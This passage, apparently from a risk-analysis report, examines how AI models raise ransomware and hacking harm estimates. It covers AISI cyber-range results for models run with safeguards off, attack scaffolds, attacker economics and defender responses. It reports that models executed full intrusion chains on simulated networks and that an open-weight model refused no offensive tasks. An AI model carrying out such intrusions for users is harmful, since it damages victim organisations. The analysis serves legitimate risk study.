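The product isn't a fair prediction, because not every scenario needs each of the three areas exactly once. It suggests that the newer model should do about a quarter better on whole scenarios, but that model did more than twice as well, even though the differences on separate tasks were fairly small. Repetition could explain this. A scenario that needed each of the first two skills three times and evasion once would give 26% for Sol and 52% for Astra, which is close to what Irregular found. Better planning could explain it equally well, and the averages don't show which explanation is right.

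### The UK AI Security Institute's ranges

Cyber ranges avoid much of the arithmetic of combining success rates from separate steps, because the model has to complete the steps in order on the same network. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has compared many models on a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a small company network with about 20 machines in four sections. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, the designers built in a path to the end, and no one defends the network.

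In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then finished it in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI later reported 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5 and 6 of 10 for a newer version of Mythos Preview. That version also finished Cooling Tower, a range no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

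Ten runs are too few to measure a success rate well. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%, so the change from two to three may be due to chance.

Average progress also predicts complete success poorly. NIST, the American standards agency, reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average and finished in one run out of ten. If every step were equally hard, an average of 17 would imply about a 96% chance of success at each step and a complete attack in one run out of four. The lower observed rate could easily be bad luck, or some later steps could be much harder than the rest. Steps also depend on each other because they share a budget. Each run had a limit of 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, so a model that uses more of them on the early steps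 has fewer left for the later ones.

Such attempts have become cheap. According to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, an attempt using the full 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The $1,000 budget of an OC1 operation would pay for 11 attempts with Claude Opus or 840 with DeepSeek. But these prices don't show whether the cheapest model would ever finish. A range where failed attempts have no consequences also corresponds to the 65% in the retry example, not to the 34%.

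AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, is the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and took five months to design, build and secure. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no planted way in. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, writes that the network separates its corporate, management and research systems, encrypts or signs its internal traffic, reserves a special workstation for administrators and runs automatic protection on its machines. The model starts on a machine connected to the network, without a password for the company's systems, and is told only to gain administrative control of the research section.

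| Model | Complete runs of Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the range to last a lot longer. The models formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

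Twelve successes in twelve runs put the true success rate on this network above about 74%. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded there, although it nearly completes The Last Ones and did well on Irregular's separate tasks. Over a long chain, fairly small improvements at each step can produce differences this large. If a chain has 32 independent steps, a model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes the whole chain in 3% of runs, and one that succeeds at each step 99% of the time completes it in 72%.

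Some features of the test helped the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do with them. One of Windows' built-in protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked the latest patches. The designers had also meant the models to break into the outward-facing machines before reaching protected internal services, but a misconfigured router let them skip that step.

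### The software around the model

Range results, like puzzle scores, depend on the scaffold. Brian Singer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University gave an early demonstration in *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Execute Multistage Network Attacks* (2025). They built ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines, and the leading models of the time completed none of the attacks when working directly with a command line. The researchers then added software called Incalmo, which turned a model's general instructions, such as to scan a network or take over a machine, into detailed commands. With Incalmo, models achieved at least some of their goals in nine of the ten networks. Some smaller models fully succeeded in five, though larger models had fully succeeded in none without the software.

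The models in that study were evidently better at deciding what to do than at typing the right commands. A score for the model alone would not have reflected its skill at deciding what to do, because errors in the commands ended the attack before that skill mattered.

*APT-Agent* (2026) tests one model, the now old GPT-4o, under three programs. Each program attacked seven vulnerable network services ten times each. GPT-4o succeeded in 84% of the runs with APT-Agent, 49% with Script Kiddie and 19% with PentestGPT. APT-Agent's developers ran the test themselves, and the targets were simple, but a more than fourfold difference with the same model is hard to attribute to chance.

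*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the consulting firm Booz Allen, makes the broader claim that attack software can "dramatically amplify" a model's abilities, and that tests of models alone materially understate the risk. The firm tested 18 American and Chinese models on a company-style network, with and without passwords to start from, and used the network's logs to score how far each got through seven stages. All but one broke in. Four took full control of the domain, another four got as far as moving between machines, and two got as far as obtaining passwords. By the firm's standard, only Claude Mythos could carry out the full kill chain, though a later addendum with newer models replaces the original rankings.

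The first part of that claim fits the other evidence. But Booz Allen sells cyber services to the US government, and the same report urges the country to speed up its work on AI for attack and defence. The report's index is also an odd measure of an attack chain, because it averages the score for progress through the network (86 for Mythos) with the score for finding vulnerabilities (74). Strength in one therefore makes up for weakness in the other, which wouldn't happen in a chain that needs both.

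A larger test from June 2026 ran 19 models against 300 servers using one general-purpose scaffold. Tech Times' *AI Hacking Agents Reach 69.3% in New Test* (2026) reports success rates from 10.7% to 69.3%. Each server ran one vulnerable service alongside one secure service, or three secure services in the harder version, and the agent had to work out which was vulnerable. The 300 targets give much better coverage than a single cyber range, but of a shorter attack, since the agent only had to break into one server. Every server had a way in, so a modeller would still have to multiply the result by the share of real companies that have one.

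An attack-chain model therefore needs to specify how attackers use the AI, as well as which AI they use. Experts asked about "the best AI of October 2025" may give quite different probabilities depending on whether they picture a gang typing questions into a chatbot or running a well-built agent, and either reading fits the question. Agent software can also spread after an AI's release, so the uplift from the AI may keep growing while its published score stays the same.

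### What the ranges leave out

AISI has not published results from any test in which a security team responds to the attack. Zero Energy has automatic protection on its machines, but no person or AI model investigates the alerts. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, while the better of CISA's two organisations isolated infected machines within 20 minutes. Whether that would have stopped the model depends on how easily defenders could detect it. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, finds that the AI systems it tested leave warning signals when they face defences, that their results vary a lot from run to run, and that they struggle with long sequences of steps after getting in. Its tests predate the Astra models, which may have overcome the last two problems, but Irregular's scores for evasion hardly changed between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

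Even a range with defenders would lack some of the consequences of getting caught. A criminal who trips an alarm can lose servers, stolen passwords or an exploit that took weeks to make, and may go to prison. In a range, the next run starts from the same position even if the last one was detected.

Most ranges have no real users either, which removes people who might notice an attack but also people who might help it by clicking on a link or approving a false request. Irregular's scenarios include simulated employees who vary in how cautious they are, which is an improvement if their behaviour is realistic. Zero Energy lacks cloud services, which most companies now depend on, and the old, forgotten systems that build up in a real network. Without those old systems, it may well be harder to attack than an ordinary company. At one of CISA's two organisations, the red team got in through a web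 application that still had its default passwords.

The largest gap may be that each range is a single network. Twelve runs on Zero Energy measure how much the model's performance varies on that network, but they can't show how networks differ between companies, like the soft and hard ones in the earlier example. A model that beats a hardened range every time could presumably beat many weaker networks too. Estimating how many real networks are weaker in the ways that matter to an attacker requires data on companies, which testing more models won't provide.

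### Replace the product or calibrate it?

The two approaches give very different numbers. With both benchmarks saturated, the simulated experts' estimates imply that a ransomware gang that gets past Initial Access completes the rest of the attack about 17% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra completed the Zero Energy range every time. If a modeller replaced the estimates for those later steps with the range result, the model would predict that almost six times as many break-ins lead to a completed attack.

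That would be a mistake because Zero Energy ends when the model gains administrative control. It doesn't test whether a gang could find the valuable files, copy them and encrypt the originals. It also has no staff to interrupt the attack, and a gang may only have access to models with safeguards. But the experts behind the 17% had to guess from a model's results on puzzles how well it would combine its skills. The Astra models have now combined these skills on a network with no planted path, so an estimate that ignores this is out of date.

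Ranges are more useful for calibration. Evaluators could run a model through a range from the start and record, for each step, what share of the runs that reach it also pass it. These shares are the probabilities the exact rule requires, and their product equals the share of complete runs. Evaluators could then start separate runs at each step from a prepared position, as ordinary benchmarks do. If the separate success rates multiply to 22% and the model completes 38% of its full runs, multiplying separate scores gives too low an answer for that range, and modellers know roughly by how much. But they couldn't apply the same correction to a longer attack. In the example of soft and hard companies, the true figure is 1.75 times the product of the averages after three steps and 19 times after nine.

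Such an exercise would need both weak and strong ranges, some of them with defenders who can end the attack. Modellers could then weight the results by how common each kind of network is among the victims in their scenario. They would also need runs by people without AI as a baseline, because without one even a perfect score on a range isn't an estimate of uplift. Zorz notes that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

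## How many attackers would use AI, and how would attackers and defenders adapt?

In the ransomware baseline, ten gangs attack small firms, and each makes 200 attempts a year. Both numbers are hard to check because gangs don't disclose their members or their failed attempts.

### From 700 affiliates to ten gangs

Murray and colleagues begin with affiliates, the people and gangs who carry out attacks using ransomware from a larger group. LockBit had 193 of them in its prime. The modellers assume that three leading suppliers have 150 affiliates each and that five others have 50 each, which makes 700. They then narrow this down:

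| Assumption | Number left |
|---|---|
| Affiliates of eight ransomware suppliers | 700 |
| A third are OC3 gangs of about ten people | 200 |
| 40% of these go after firms of the right size | 80 |
| 40% of these both steal and encrypt data | 32 |
| 29% of these get in by exploiting a vulnerability | 10 |

The starting figure covers only eight suppliers, although the modellers' own sources suggest that about 80 were active. Three groups carried out 53% of attacks, so most of the omitted suppliers are probably small, but together they could add many affiliates.

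The shares are no more certain. The modellers give no source for the first share. For the share of gangs that both steal and encrypt data, the published figures they found ranged from 30% to 96%, partly because some sources counted any theft of data. They chose 40% because it seemed the most directly usable. Using 90% would have given about 21 gangs. They also multiply the shares as if they were unrelated, assuming that gangs preferring small firms are as likely as any others to encrypt data or exploit a vulnerability.

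Some of the evidence is also about attacks rather than gangs. In one source, for example, 39% of ransomware attacks hit firms with revenues of $10m to $50m. This could mean that about 40% of gangs attack only such firms, or that every gang aims about 40% of its attacks at them. Similarly, the number of attacks comes out about the same whether ten gangs specialise in this scenario or all 200 spend about 5% of their attempts on it. But in the second case, attacks of this kind could rise twentyfold without any new criminals, if all 200 gangs put all their attempts into it. Some participants in the modellers' expert workshop expected a shift in this direction, with more of the 200 gangs turning to small firms or to double extortion.

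The modellers' range for the number of gangs is 1 to 40. They got the low end by setting three of the shares low at once (10%, 25% and 20%) and the high end by setting all three high (50%, 50% and 70%). This makes the range too wide, because all three shares are unlikely to be that far off in the same direction. But the modellers also kept the 700 fixed, which makes the range too narrow, and the paper doesn't show which error is larger.

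### Two hundred attempts a year

Murray and colleagues made three estimates of how often a gang attacks. The first is based on how many attempts its members have time for. An attempt takes 4.25 working days on average, which the modellers rounded up to five. If six of the ten members work on attacks while the rest look after tools and servers, the gang can make six attempts a week. The modellers thought this was too many for a small group to organise, so they halved it to three a week, or about 150 a year. Without the rounding and halving, the estimate would have been nearly 370 a year.

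The second estimate works backwards from successful attacks to attempts. LockBit's affiliates hit about 2,500 victims in four years, or roughly three per affiliate per year, and the modellers' other sources suggest four to six. The modellers conclude that one person completes three or four attacks a year. They assume that about 10% of attempts succeed, so one person would make about 35 attempts a year and a gang of ten would make about 350.

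For the third estimate, the modellers suppose that a gang needs roughly one ransom a month to stay motivated. If 10% of attempts succeed and 30% of victims pay, the gang would need to make 400 attempts a year to collect 12 ransoms.

They settled on 200, with a range of 75 to 500, giving most weight to the first estimate. But the other two estimates assume a success rate of 10%, and the rate in the finished model is 6.4%. At that rate, the second estimate would be about 550 and the third 625, both above the top of the range.

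Another problem with the second estimate is that it treats each affiliate as one person, whereas the modellers allow an affiliate to be a group of ten when they count gangs. Their totals of about 3,000 people and 700 affiliates imply an average of about four people per affiliate. If each affiliate had three or four successes a year, a gang of ten would have about eight. At a 10% success rate, that would take around 80 attempts, not 350.

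Better records of successful attacks wouldn't settle the question, because, like the gangs' income, they constrain only the product of attempts and success rate. All three baselines in the table give a gang 12.8 successes a year and cause the same harm, but the effect of AI can be very different:

| Baseline | Harm if AI raises the success rate to 20% | Harm if AI raises attempts to 600 |
|---|---|---|
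| 200 attempts at 6.4% | 3.1 times as high | 3 times as high |
| 400 attempts at 3.2% | 6.3 times as high | 1.5 times as high |
| 64 attempts at 20% | No change | 9.4 times as high |

The 15.6-fold ceiling on success per attempt changes as well, to 31 with 400 attempts and 5 with 64.

To find the right split, researchers would need to count failed attempts, and they would first have to agree on what an attempt is. One source cited in the paper reports 493 million ransomware attempts worldwide in 2022. Murray and colleagues calculate that this would be about 160,000 attempts a year for each person in the ransomware business, and they suspect that such figures include every deceptive email or automated scan. They found no statistics that use their model's definition of an attempt.

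### What an attempt earns and costs

Whether AI would bring in more attackers depends partly on how well the crime pays. In the model, each attempt has a 6.4% chance of success, and a successful one brings an expected ransom of $165,000, so an attempt earns about $10,600 on average. The ransomware supplier takes 20%, which leaves the attacker about $8,450.

The cost is much less certain. A Russian professional earning $30,000 a year costs about $120 per working day, so 4.25 days of labour cost about $510. But Murray and colleagues also cite an estimate that some ransomware groups spend at least $100,000 a month on salaries, servers, tools and other expenses. A group making 200 attempts a year would then spend at least $6,000 on each attempt.

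| Per attempt | Labour only | All running costs |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $510 | $6,000 |
| Profit after the supplier's share | $7,940 | $2,450 |
| Success rate needed to break even | 0.4% | 4.5% |
| Profit if AI halves the cost | $8,190 | $5,450 |

If labour were the only cost, the gang would make more than $15 of profit for every dollar it spent. If cost were the barrier, far more people would presumably be doing this, so something else must be keeping them out, such as a lack of skill or criminal contacts, or fear of prison. Making attacks cheaper would then attract few new attackers, though AI that replaced scarce skills might attract more.

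When all running costs are included, the gang's success rate isn't far above break-even. Halving those costs would more than double the profit. The simulated experts' estimates imply that the AI of October 2025 would raise the success rate by a factor of 1.6, which would triple the profit. Cheaper or more reliable attacks could therefore attract many more criminals.

The true cost is probably in between. It is unclear from the source whether the $100,000 refers to an affiliate or a whole ransomware operation. Ten salaries of $30,000 a year come to only $25,000 a month, and the modellers estimate that hardware and software cost less than $10,000. On those figures, an attempt would cost at most about $2,100.

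Much of this cost is also fixed. A gang has to pay its members and rent its servers whether it makes 200 attempts or 300, so when it considers attacking one more company, only the extra work and risk matter. People deciding whether to start a gang have to count the fixed costs too. AI could help them most by reducing the number of people they need. If two people with AI agents could do the work of ten, they would need less money to start and fewer partners they could trust.

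### Will criminals use what works in a test?

In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda criticise many evaluators for not asking whether attackers would want to use a model. They suggest considering whether the model cuts costs, lets attackers work on many victims at once, is usable by unskilled people, and gets past defences at least as well as existing methods.

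Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. The FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in phishing reports in 2023, even though ChatGPT had come out in November 2022 and language models write good deceptive emails cheaply. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry group, recorded a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away internet domain names. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails probably wasn't what limited phishing. They also mention an argument by the researcher Cormac Herley that scammers make their emails implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. More convincing emails would be a disadvantage for these scammers.

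A count of phishing attacks would not show whether criminals had used AI to write the same number of emails with less work or to fool more recipients. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also acknowledge that adoption may be slow.

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) gives a more general reason why attackers ignore methods that work. Florêncio and Herley argue that an attack on many people has to make money on average, which would explain why most internet users come to no harm in a given year even though so many have weak security. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally get a thief into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the thief could steal.

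AI could change this calculation. Suppose knowing a dog's name lets an attacker into one account in 10,000, and that account yields $1,000. Each name is worth ten cents on average. If finding one takes a dollar's worth of a person's time, nobody will bother, but if an AI agent can do it for five cents, the attack is profitable. Criminals would have had no reason to use the method before, so past records would not help predict it.

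Attack-chain models work badly for kinds of attack that nobody attempts today. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium plant. If nobody does this now, the baseline numbers of attackers and attempts are zero, and multiplying zero by any uplift still gives zero. The modellers would have to estimate the new numbers directly instead of scaling up a baseline.

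In early 2025, Lukošiūtė and Swanda applied their own approach to chatbots that answer attackers' technical questions. The three leading models they tested agreed to help with at least 90% of the requests and answered between a third and just over half correctly. Lukošiūtė and Swanda still rated the risk as moderate, because such a chatbot saves an attacker some time but doesn't let anyone attack many more victims. They were more worried about AI that could automate the work after a break-in, especially if it became freely available. AI agents have since completed long attacks on simulated networks, sometimes for under $100, so by the same criteria criminals now have much better reasons to adopt such agents.

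### New gangs, busier gangs and bigger victims

Besides bringing in new gangs and making existing ones busier, AI could let them take on bigger victims, which might increase the harm without increasing the number of attacks. For the numbers of gangs and attempts, SaferAI's simulated experts gave these most likely values in the small-firm ransomware scenario:

| | No AI | Best AI of October 2025 | Both benchmarks saturated |
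|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |

Together, these imply about 30% more attempts with 2025 AI and a little over twice as many with AI that saturates the benchmarks. The uncertainty is very large. In the saturated case, the 5th and 95th percentiles for the number of gangs are 5 and 64.

The simulated experts disagreed mainly about what keeps new gangs out. Some thought it was technical skill, which AI could supply. Others pointed to money, criminal contacts, the ability to run a team and willingness to take risks. The human experts raised much the same objections when they mentioned LockBit's deposit and the value of a known name.

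New gangs may also carry out fewer attacks than established ones. One human expert noted that the top eight initial access brokers, who sell ways into companies' networks, account for 80% of all listings, and thought that ransomware affiliates were probably similar. If a few busy gangs carry out most attacks, two inexperienced newcomers won't add 20% to the total. But the model multiplies the number of gangs by an average number of attempts, so unless the experts lower that average, each newcomer adds as many attempts as an established gang.

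AI can speed up existing gangs' technical work, which the human experts thought took the most time. They were less sure that gangs would want to attack more often, since that would attract attention. The simulated experts also mentioned that gangs would need more servers and people to check the AI's work. The number of attempts per attacker was not the largest source of change in any of SaferAI's nine scenarios.

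The modellers compared their paired scenarios to see whether attackers would move to bigger victims. They found no clear sign of this in ransomware, where the number of gangs attacking small firms rose but the number attacking large firms hardly did. The number of attackers grew more for the major power company than for the regional one, especially with the most capable AI, but the number of successful attacks grew less for the major company.

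These comparisons can't really show attackers moving between scenarios, because the modellers estimated each scenario separately. A gang that switches to large firms should disappear from the small-firm scenario, but the method doesn't ensure this. If two of the ten gangs move to larger victims, where they succeed half as often but do ten times the damage per successful attack, harm to small firms falls from $102m to $82m a year, while the two gangs do $102m of damage to large ones. Total harm rises by 80%, although the numbers of gangs and attempts haven't changed.

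### Who can get the models?

Murray and colleagues assume that every attacker in a scenario has unrestricted use of the AI. They acknowledge that safeguards could prevent this, and suggest adding a factor for the probability that an attacker gets full access. They left this factor out because they think determined attackers could already use most of what the leading models could do.

Such a factor should apply only to the extra harm, since gangs without the AI still attack. If AI would double the harm and half of the attacks come from gangs that have it, total harm rises by 50%. The share of attacks matters more than the share of gangs, because the busiest gangs may be the first to get access.

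Gangs that can't use the best closed models can turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, these were six to seven months behind closed models in cyber capabilities in October 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from earlier that year, put the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. The two 2026 estimates overlap, so they don't show whether the gap has started to widen again.

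Safeguards offer little protection once a model is downloadable. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that, in a SaferAI test, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks it was given. It is therefore reasonable to assume that attackers in general have unrestricted access to AI models, but some time after the most capable models first appear. An estimate for the best AI of October 2025 would apply to what any gang could download by about May 2026. Gangs would still need time to build or obtain the software that turns a model into an effective agent.

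Half a year can matter a lot when capabilities jump, as they did between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on AISI's hardest range. If open-weight models make the same jump some months later, defenders have those months to prepare. In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, issued a call to action. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes the call to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep these capabilities from malicious users, and agrees with that view.

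### How defenders might respond

SaferAI's team left any response by defenders out of its models because it expects attackers to adopt AI faster, though it says a response would be easy to add. With both benchmarks saturated, the simulated experts' estimates roughly double the chain probability. Defenders could cancel this by making a single step half as likely to succeed, or by making each of the nine uncertain steps about 8% less likely to succeed. They could in principle go further and push a step's probability towards zero, while attackers can't raise it above 100%.

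In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace, nine that defenders do, and 48 other claims about cyber conflict, and considers how AI might affect each. Lohn concludes that there is no single answer to which side AI will favor, because it will help attackers in some respects and defenders in others, and describes these assessments as preliminary.

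AI can find flaws and write patches faster, but according to Lohn, writing the patch has rarely been the main problem. Installing it usually takes much longer, because administrators have to check that it won't break anything and may have to take systems offline. Lohn therefore expects AI to help more by testing updates than by writing them.

A published fix can help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, another open-weight model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received the updates. If AI leads software companies to publish more fixes but customers don't install them any faster, attackers will have more flaws to choose from.

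Faster patching might also reduce total harm less than it reduces harm to the companies that patch. In the ransomware scenario, each attempt begins with a company that has a vulnerable application, so patching doesn't change the probability of success at any step. A gang that finds one company patched will try another, so patching can reduce the number of attempts only if gangs start to run out of vulnerable companies. Murray and colleagues see no shortage among the tens of millions of small and medium-sized firms worldwide. But gangs may run out sooner than that figure suggests, because the scenario requires victims with 75 to 250 employees and most of these firms are much smaller.

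Defences inside the network would help even if gangs had plenty of targets. Lohn expects AI to make up for some of the shortage of security staff, particularly in small organisations, by setting up standard protections and investigating alerts. This might have helped one of the organisations that CISA's red team broke into, where false alarms had made the real ones hard to spot. Defenders can also give their AI as much computing power and information as they like, while an attacker's agent has to avoid detection. Better backups would reduce recovery costs, which make up most of the damage in the ransomware model.

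Attackers also need servers and accounts that defenders can't easily trace or block, and Lohn suggests that supplying these could become a bottleneck if the rest of the attack speeds up. For example, a gang might use AI to attempt three times as many attacks, but if defenders shut down its servers three times as often, the gang may spend much of the time it saved replacing them.

Companies are using AI to write more software and building AI into more of their products, so defenders have more to protect. Attackers may be able to deceive the AI that guards a network, or trick it into shutting down the systems it is supposed to protect. If staff forget how to run equipment by hand, the same attack could do more damage.

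Lohn also expects that if attacking became much easier, some organisations would disconnect systems or withdraw services before they were attacked. Losing those systems and services would also be a harm from AI-assisted hacking, but a model that multiplies the number of successful attacks by the damage from each wouldn't include it.

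## How large and how uncertain are the resulting harm estimates?

In seven of SaferAI's nine scenarios, the estimated yearly harm is higher when attackers use the best AI of October 2025 than when they use none. The estimate rises most for the phishing scenario, which models invoice fraud by amateurs, and falls for espionage by a top state and ransomware against large firms. Murray and colleagues express each change as the average harm with AI divided by the average harm without it. Their models generally show a further clear increase in estimated harm with AI that has saturated both benchmarks.

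The results show no strong link between the attackers' skill and the size of the change, so they support neither the common idea that AI mainly helps amateurs nor the idea that it mainly helps experts.

### Why two estimates fell

Murray and colleagues give the same two reasons for the falls as for the negative shares for Initial Access. The simulated experts thought AI tools could hinder attackers, and they often gave narrower ranges than the baseline. They expected a top state's hackers to avoid most of the hindrance. In the large-firm ransomware scenario, they expected it to affect the size of the ransom.

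A narrower range can lower estimated harm even when a simulated expert predicts no change. Suppose the baseline for some quantity has a minimum of 1, a most likely value of 10 and a maximum of 40. Its average under the PERT formula is 13.5. A simulated expert who expects AI to make no difference might repeat the 10 but give a range of 5 to 15, which lowers the average to 10, a drop of 26%. If the same thing happened to the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage, estimated harm would fall by about 60%.

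The seven increases may also be too small, if the simulated experts narrowed those ranges as well.

### Which factors drive the increases

None of the four factors (actors, attempts, success and damage) is the main driver in every scenario. With 2025 AI, the chance of success per attempt rises in all the scenarios except espionage and data theft with purchased passwords. In large-firm ransomware, attacks succeed more often but total harm still falls. The number of attacks grows most in the data theft and amateur phishing scenarios, and in data theft this growth is enough to increase the harm. For espionage, all four factors fall.

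The evidence that AI lets attackers choose bigger targets is mixed, as the paired ransomware and electricity scenarios showed.

The table uses the simulated experts' most likely values for ransomware against small firms to show roughly how the factors combine. It gives each factor as a multiple of its baseline and holds constant the steps the experts didn't estimate.

| Factor | Best AI of October 2025 | Both benchmarks saturated |
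|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 1.20 | 1.77 |
| Attempts per gang | 1.08 | 1.25 |
| Chance of success per attempt | 1.63 | 2.07 |
| Damage per successful attack | 1.12 | 1.16 |
| *Yearly harm (product)* | *2.4* | *5.3* |

On a logarithmic scale, higher odds of success account for more than half of the increase in estimated harm with 2025 AI. At saturation, they account for 44%, and new gangs account for another third.

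The same values give a rough idea of what the model would predict for the AI of late 2026, which has saturated Cybench but has no published BountyBench result. If every factor that depends on Cybench takes its saturated value and the rest keep their 2025 values, yearly harm is 2.5 times the baseline, barely above the 2.4 for 2025. Nearly all of the remaining rise to 5.3 depends on BountyBench, so the missing BountyBench results matter far more to the estimate than Cybench's saturation does. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* reports that the human experts' estimates for this scenario were also much more sensitive to BountyBench than to Cybench.

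### From $9 million to $1.7 billion

These multiples come from single values. SaferAI's simulation, which draws from the whole range for each factor, gives these totals for ransomware against small firms:

| Yearly harm | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best AI of October 2025 | $8.8m | $103m | $1.75bn |
| Both benchmarks saturated | $30m | $196m | $2.9bn |

With 2025 AI, the top of the range of estimated harm is about 200 times the bottom. Moving from 2025 AI to saturation multiplies the most likely value by only 1.9, so the uncertainty about harm at one level of AI is far greater than the estimated difference between the two levels.

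The $103m estimate for 2025 AI is not directly comparable with the $102m baseline, because the two were calculated differently. The baseline is the product of the most likely values, whereas the $103m is the peak of a simulated distribution. Multiplying the most likely values for 2025 AI gives about $245m, or 2.4 times the baseline.

The peak is lower because the simulation multiplies many uncertain numbers. In most draws at least one step has a low probability, which lowers the whole product, so the results cluster at the low end. For example, multiplying the most likely step probabilities for 2025 AI gives about a 10% chance of success per attempt, but the most likely value in the simulation is 1.6%. Comparing that 1.6% with the baseline's 6.4% would wrongly suggest that AI had made the gangs' attempts a quarter as likely to succeed.

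The average is also well above the peak. One draw in 20 exceeds $1.75bn, and those draws alone add at least $87m to the average. To measure uplift properly, a modeller has to compare matching figures, as SaferAI's published ratios do. For example, the modeller can compare the average with AI to the average without it from the same simulation.

### What would narrow the range?

The table shows how uncertain the simulated experts were about each factor with 2025 AI.

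| Factor | 5th percentile | 95th percentile | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 3.7 | 58 | 16 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 71 | 588 | 8 |
| Chance of success per attempt | 0.44% | 15% | 34 |
| Recovery cost | $0.28m | $1.8m | 7 |

If the four factors vary independently and are roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, their combined range is about 200 to 1, the same as in the simulation. Squaring the logarithms of the ranges in the last column, adding them and taking the square root gives the logarithm of this combined range. Multiplying the ranges together would give nearly 30,000 to 1, but all four factors are very unlikely to be at the same extreme together.

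In the same calculation, learning any one factor exactly would still leave a wide range. Knowing the exact number of gangs would shrink the 200-to-1 range to about 90 to 1, and knowing the exact chance of success would shrink it to about 50 to 1. Murray and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for all nine scenarios, finding that all four factors contribute similar amounts of uncertainty. They use a different measure, which estimates how much the distribution of total harm would change if one factor were known.

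Even a perfect cyber evaluation would leave most of the uncertainty in the harm estimates. It could improve the estimate of how much AI raises an attack's chance of success, but much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how many gangs there are, how often they attack or how much their victims lose.

### Human experts expect a larger increase

For ransomware attacks on small firms, the human experts' estimates imply a much larger increase in total harm than the simulated experts' estimates do at both levels of AI, and the gap can exceed a factor of ten.

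The two groups gave similar probabilities for the steps, so the difference comes mainly from the quantities. If the simulated experts' estimates of two quantities, such as the number of gangs and the number of attempts, were each 70% lower, the total would be about 11 times lower.

A single very high estimate can also pull an average up a lot. Suppose eight of the nine human experts think the yearly harm is $200m and the ninth thinks it is $10bn. The average is about $1.3bn, more than six times what eight of them believe. The human panel's actual results are skewed in this way, with an average above the middle half of the distribution. The forum post about the study charts medians instead, which one extreme estimate affects much less.

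Murray and colleagues suspect that the simulated experts' totals are too low. They add in their companion paper on method that the simulated experts doubted the usefulness of a model that had saturated Cybench, because Cybench consists only of self-contained puzzles. Models that saturate Cybench have since completed long attacks on hardened cyber ranges, so the simulated experts were probably too cautious on this point. This doesn't show that the humans' dollar figures are right.

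The humans' distributions develop longer tails as the AI becomes more capable, while the simulated experts' uncertainty follows no clear pattern. The longer tails make sense because nobody had seen a model that could saturate both benchmarks. The simulated experts' narrower ranges shouldn't count as extra precision, since all five personas run on one model.

### Ratios and rankings

A ratio can be more reliable than the totals behind it. Suppose one expert thinks ransomware costs $10m a year without AI and $20m with it, while another thinks it costs $1bn without AI and $2bn with it. They disagree a hundredfold about the harm, and the combined ranges with and without AI overlap almost completely, but they agree that AI doubles the harm. The increase from 2025 AI to saturation may therefore be meaningful even though SaferAI's two ranges overlap.

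The error bars on SaferAI's ratios show the middle half of the results with AI, divided by the average baseline. They don't show how uncertain the ratios are, because they leave out uncertainty about the baseline and don't pair each expert's two estimates, as the example above does. A chart of each expert's own ratio would be more useful.

The division also leaves some errors in place. It cancels an error in the number of gangs if the modellers make the same error in both settings, but it doesn't cancel an error in the split between attempts and success rate.

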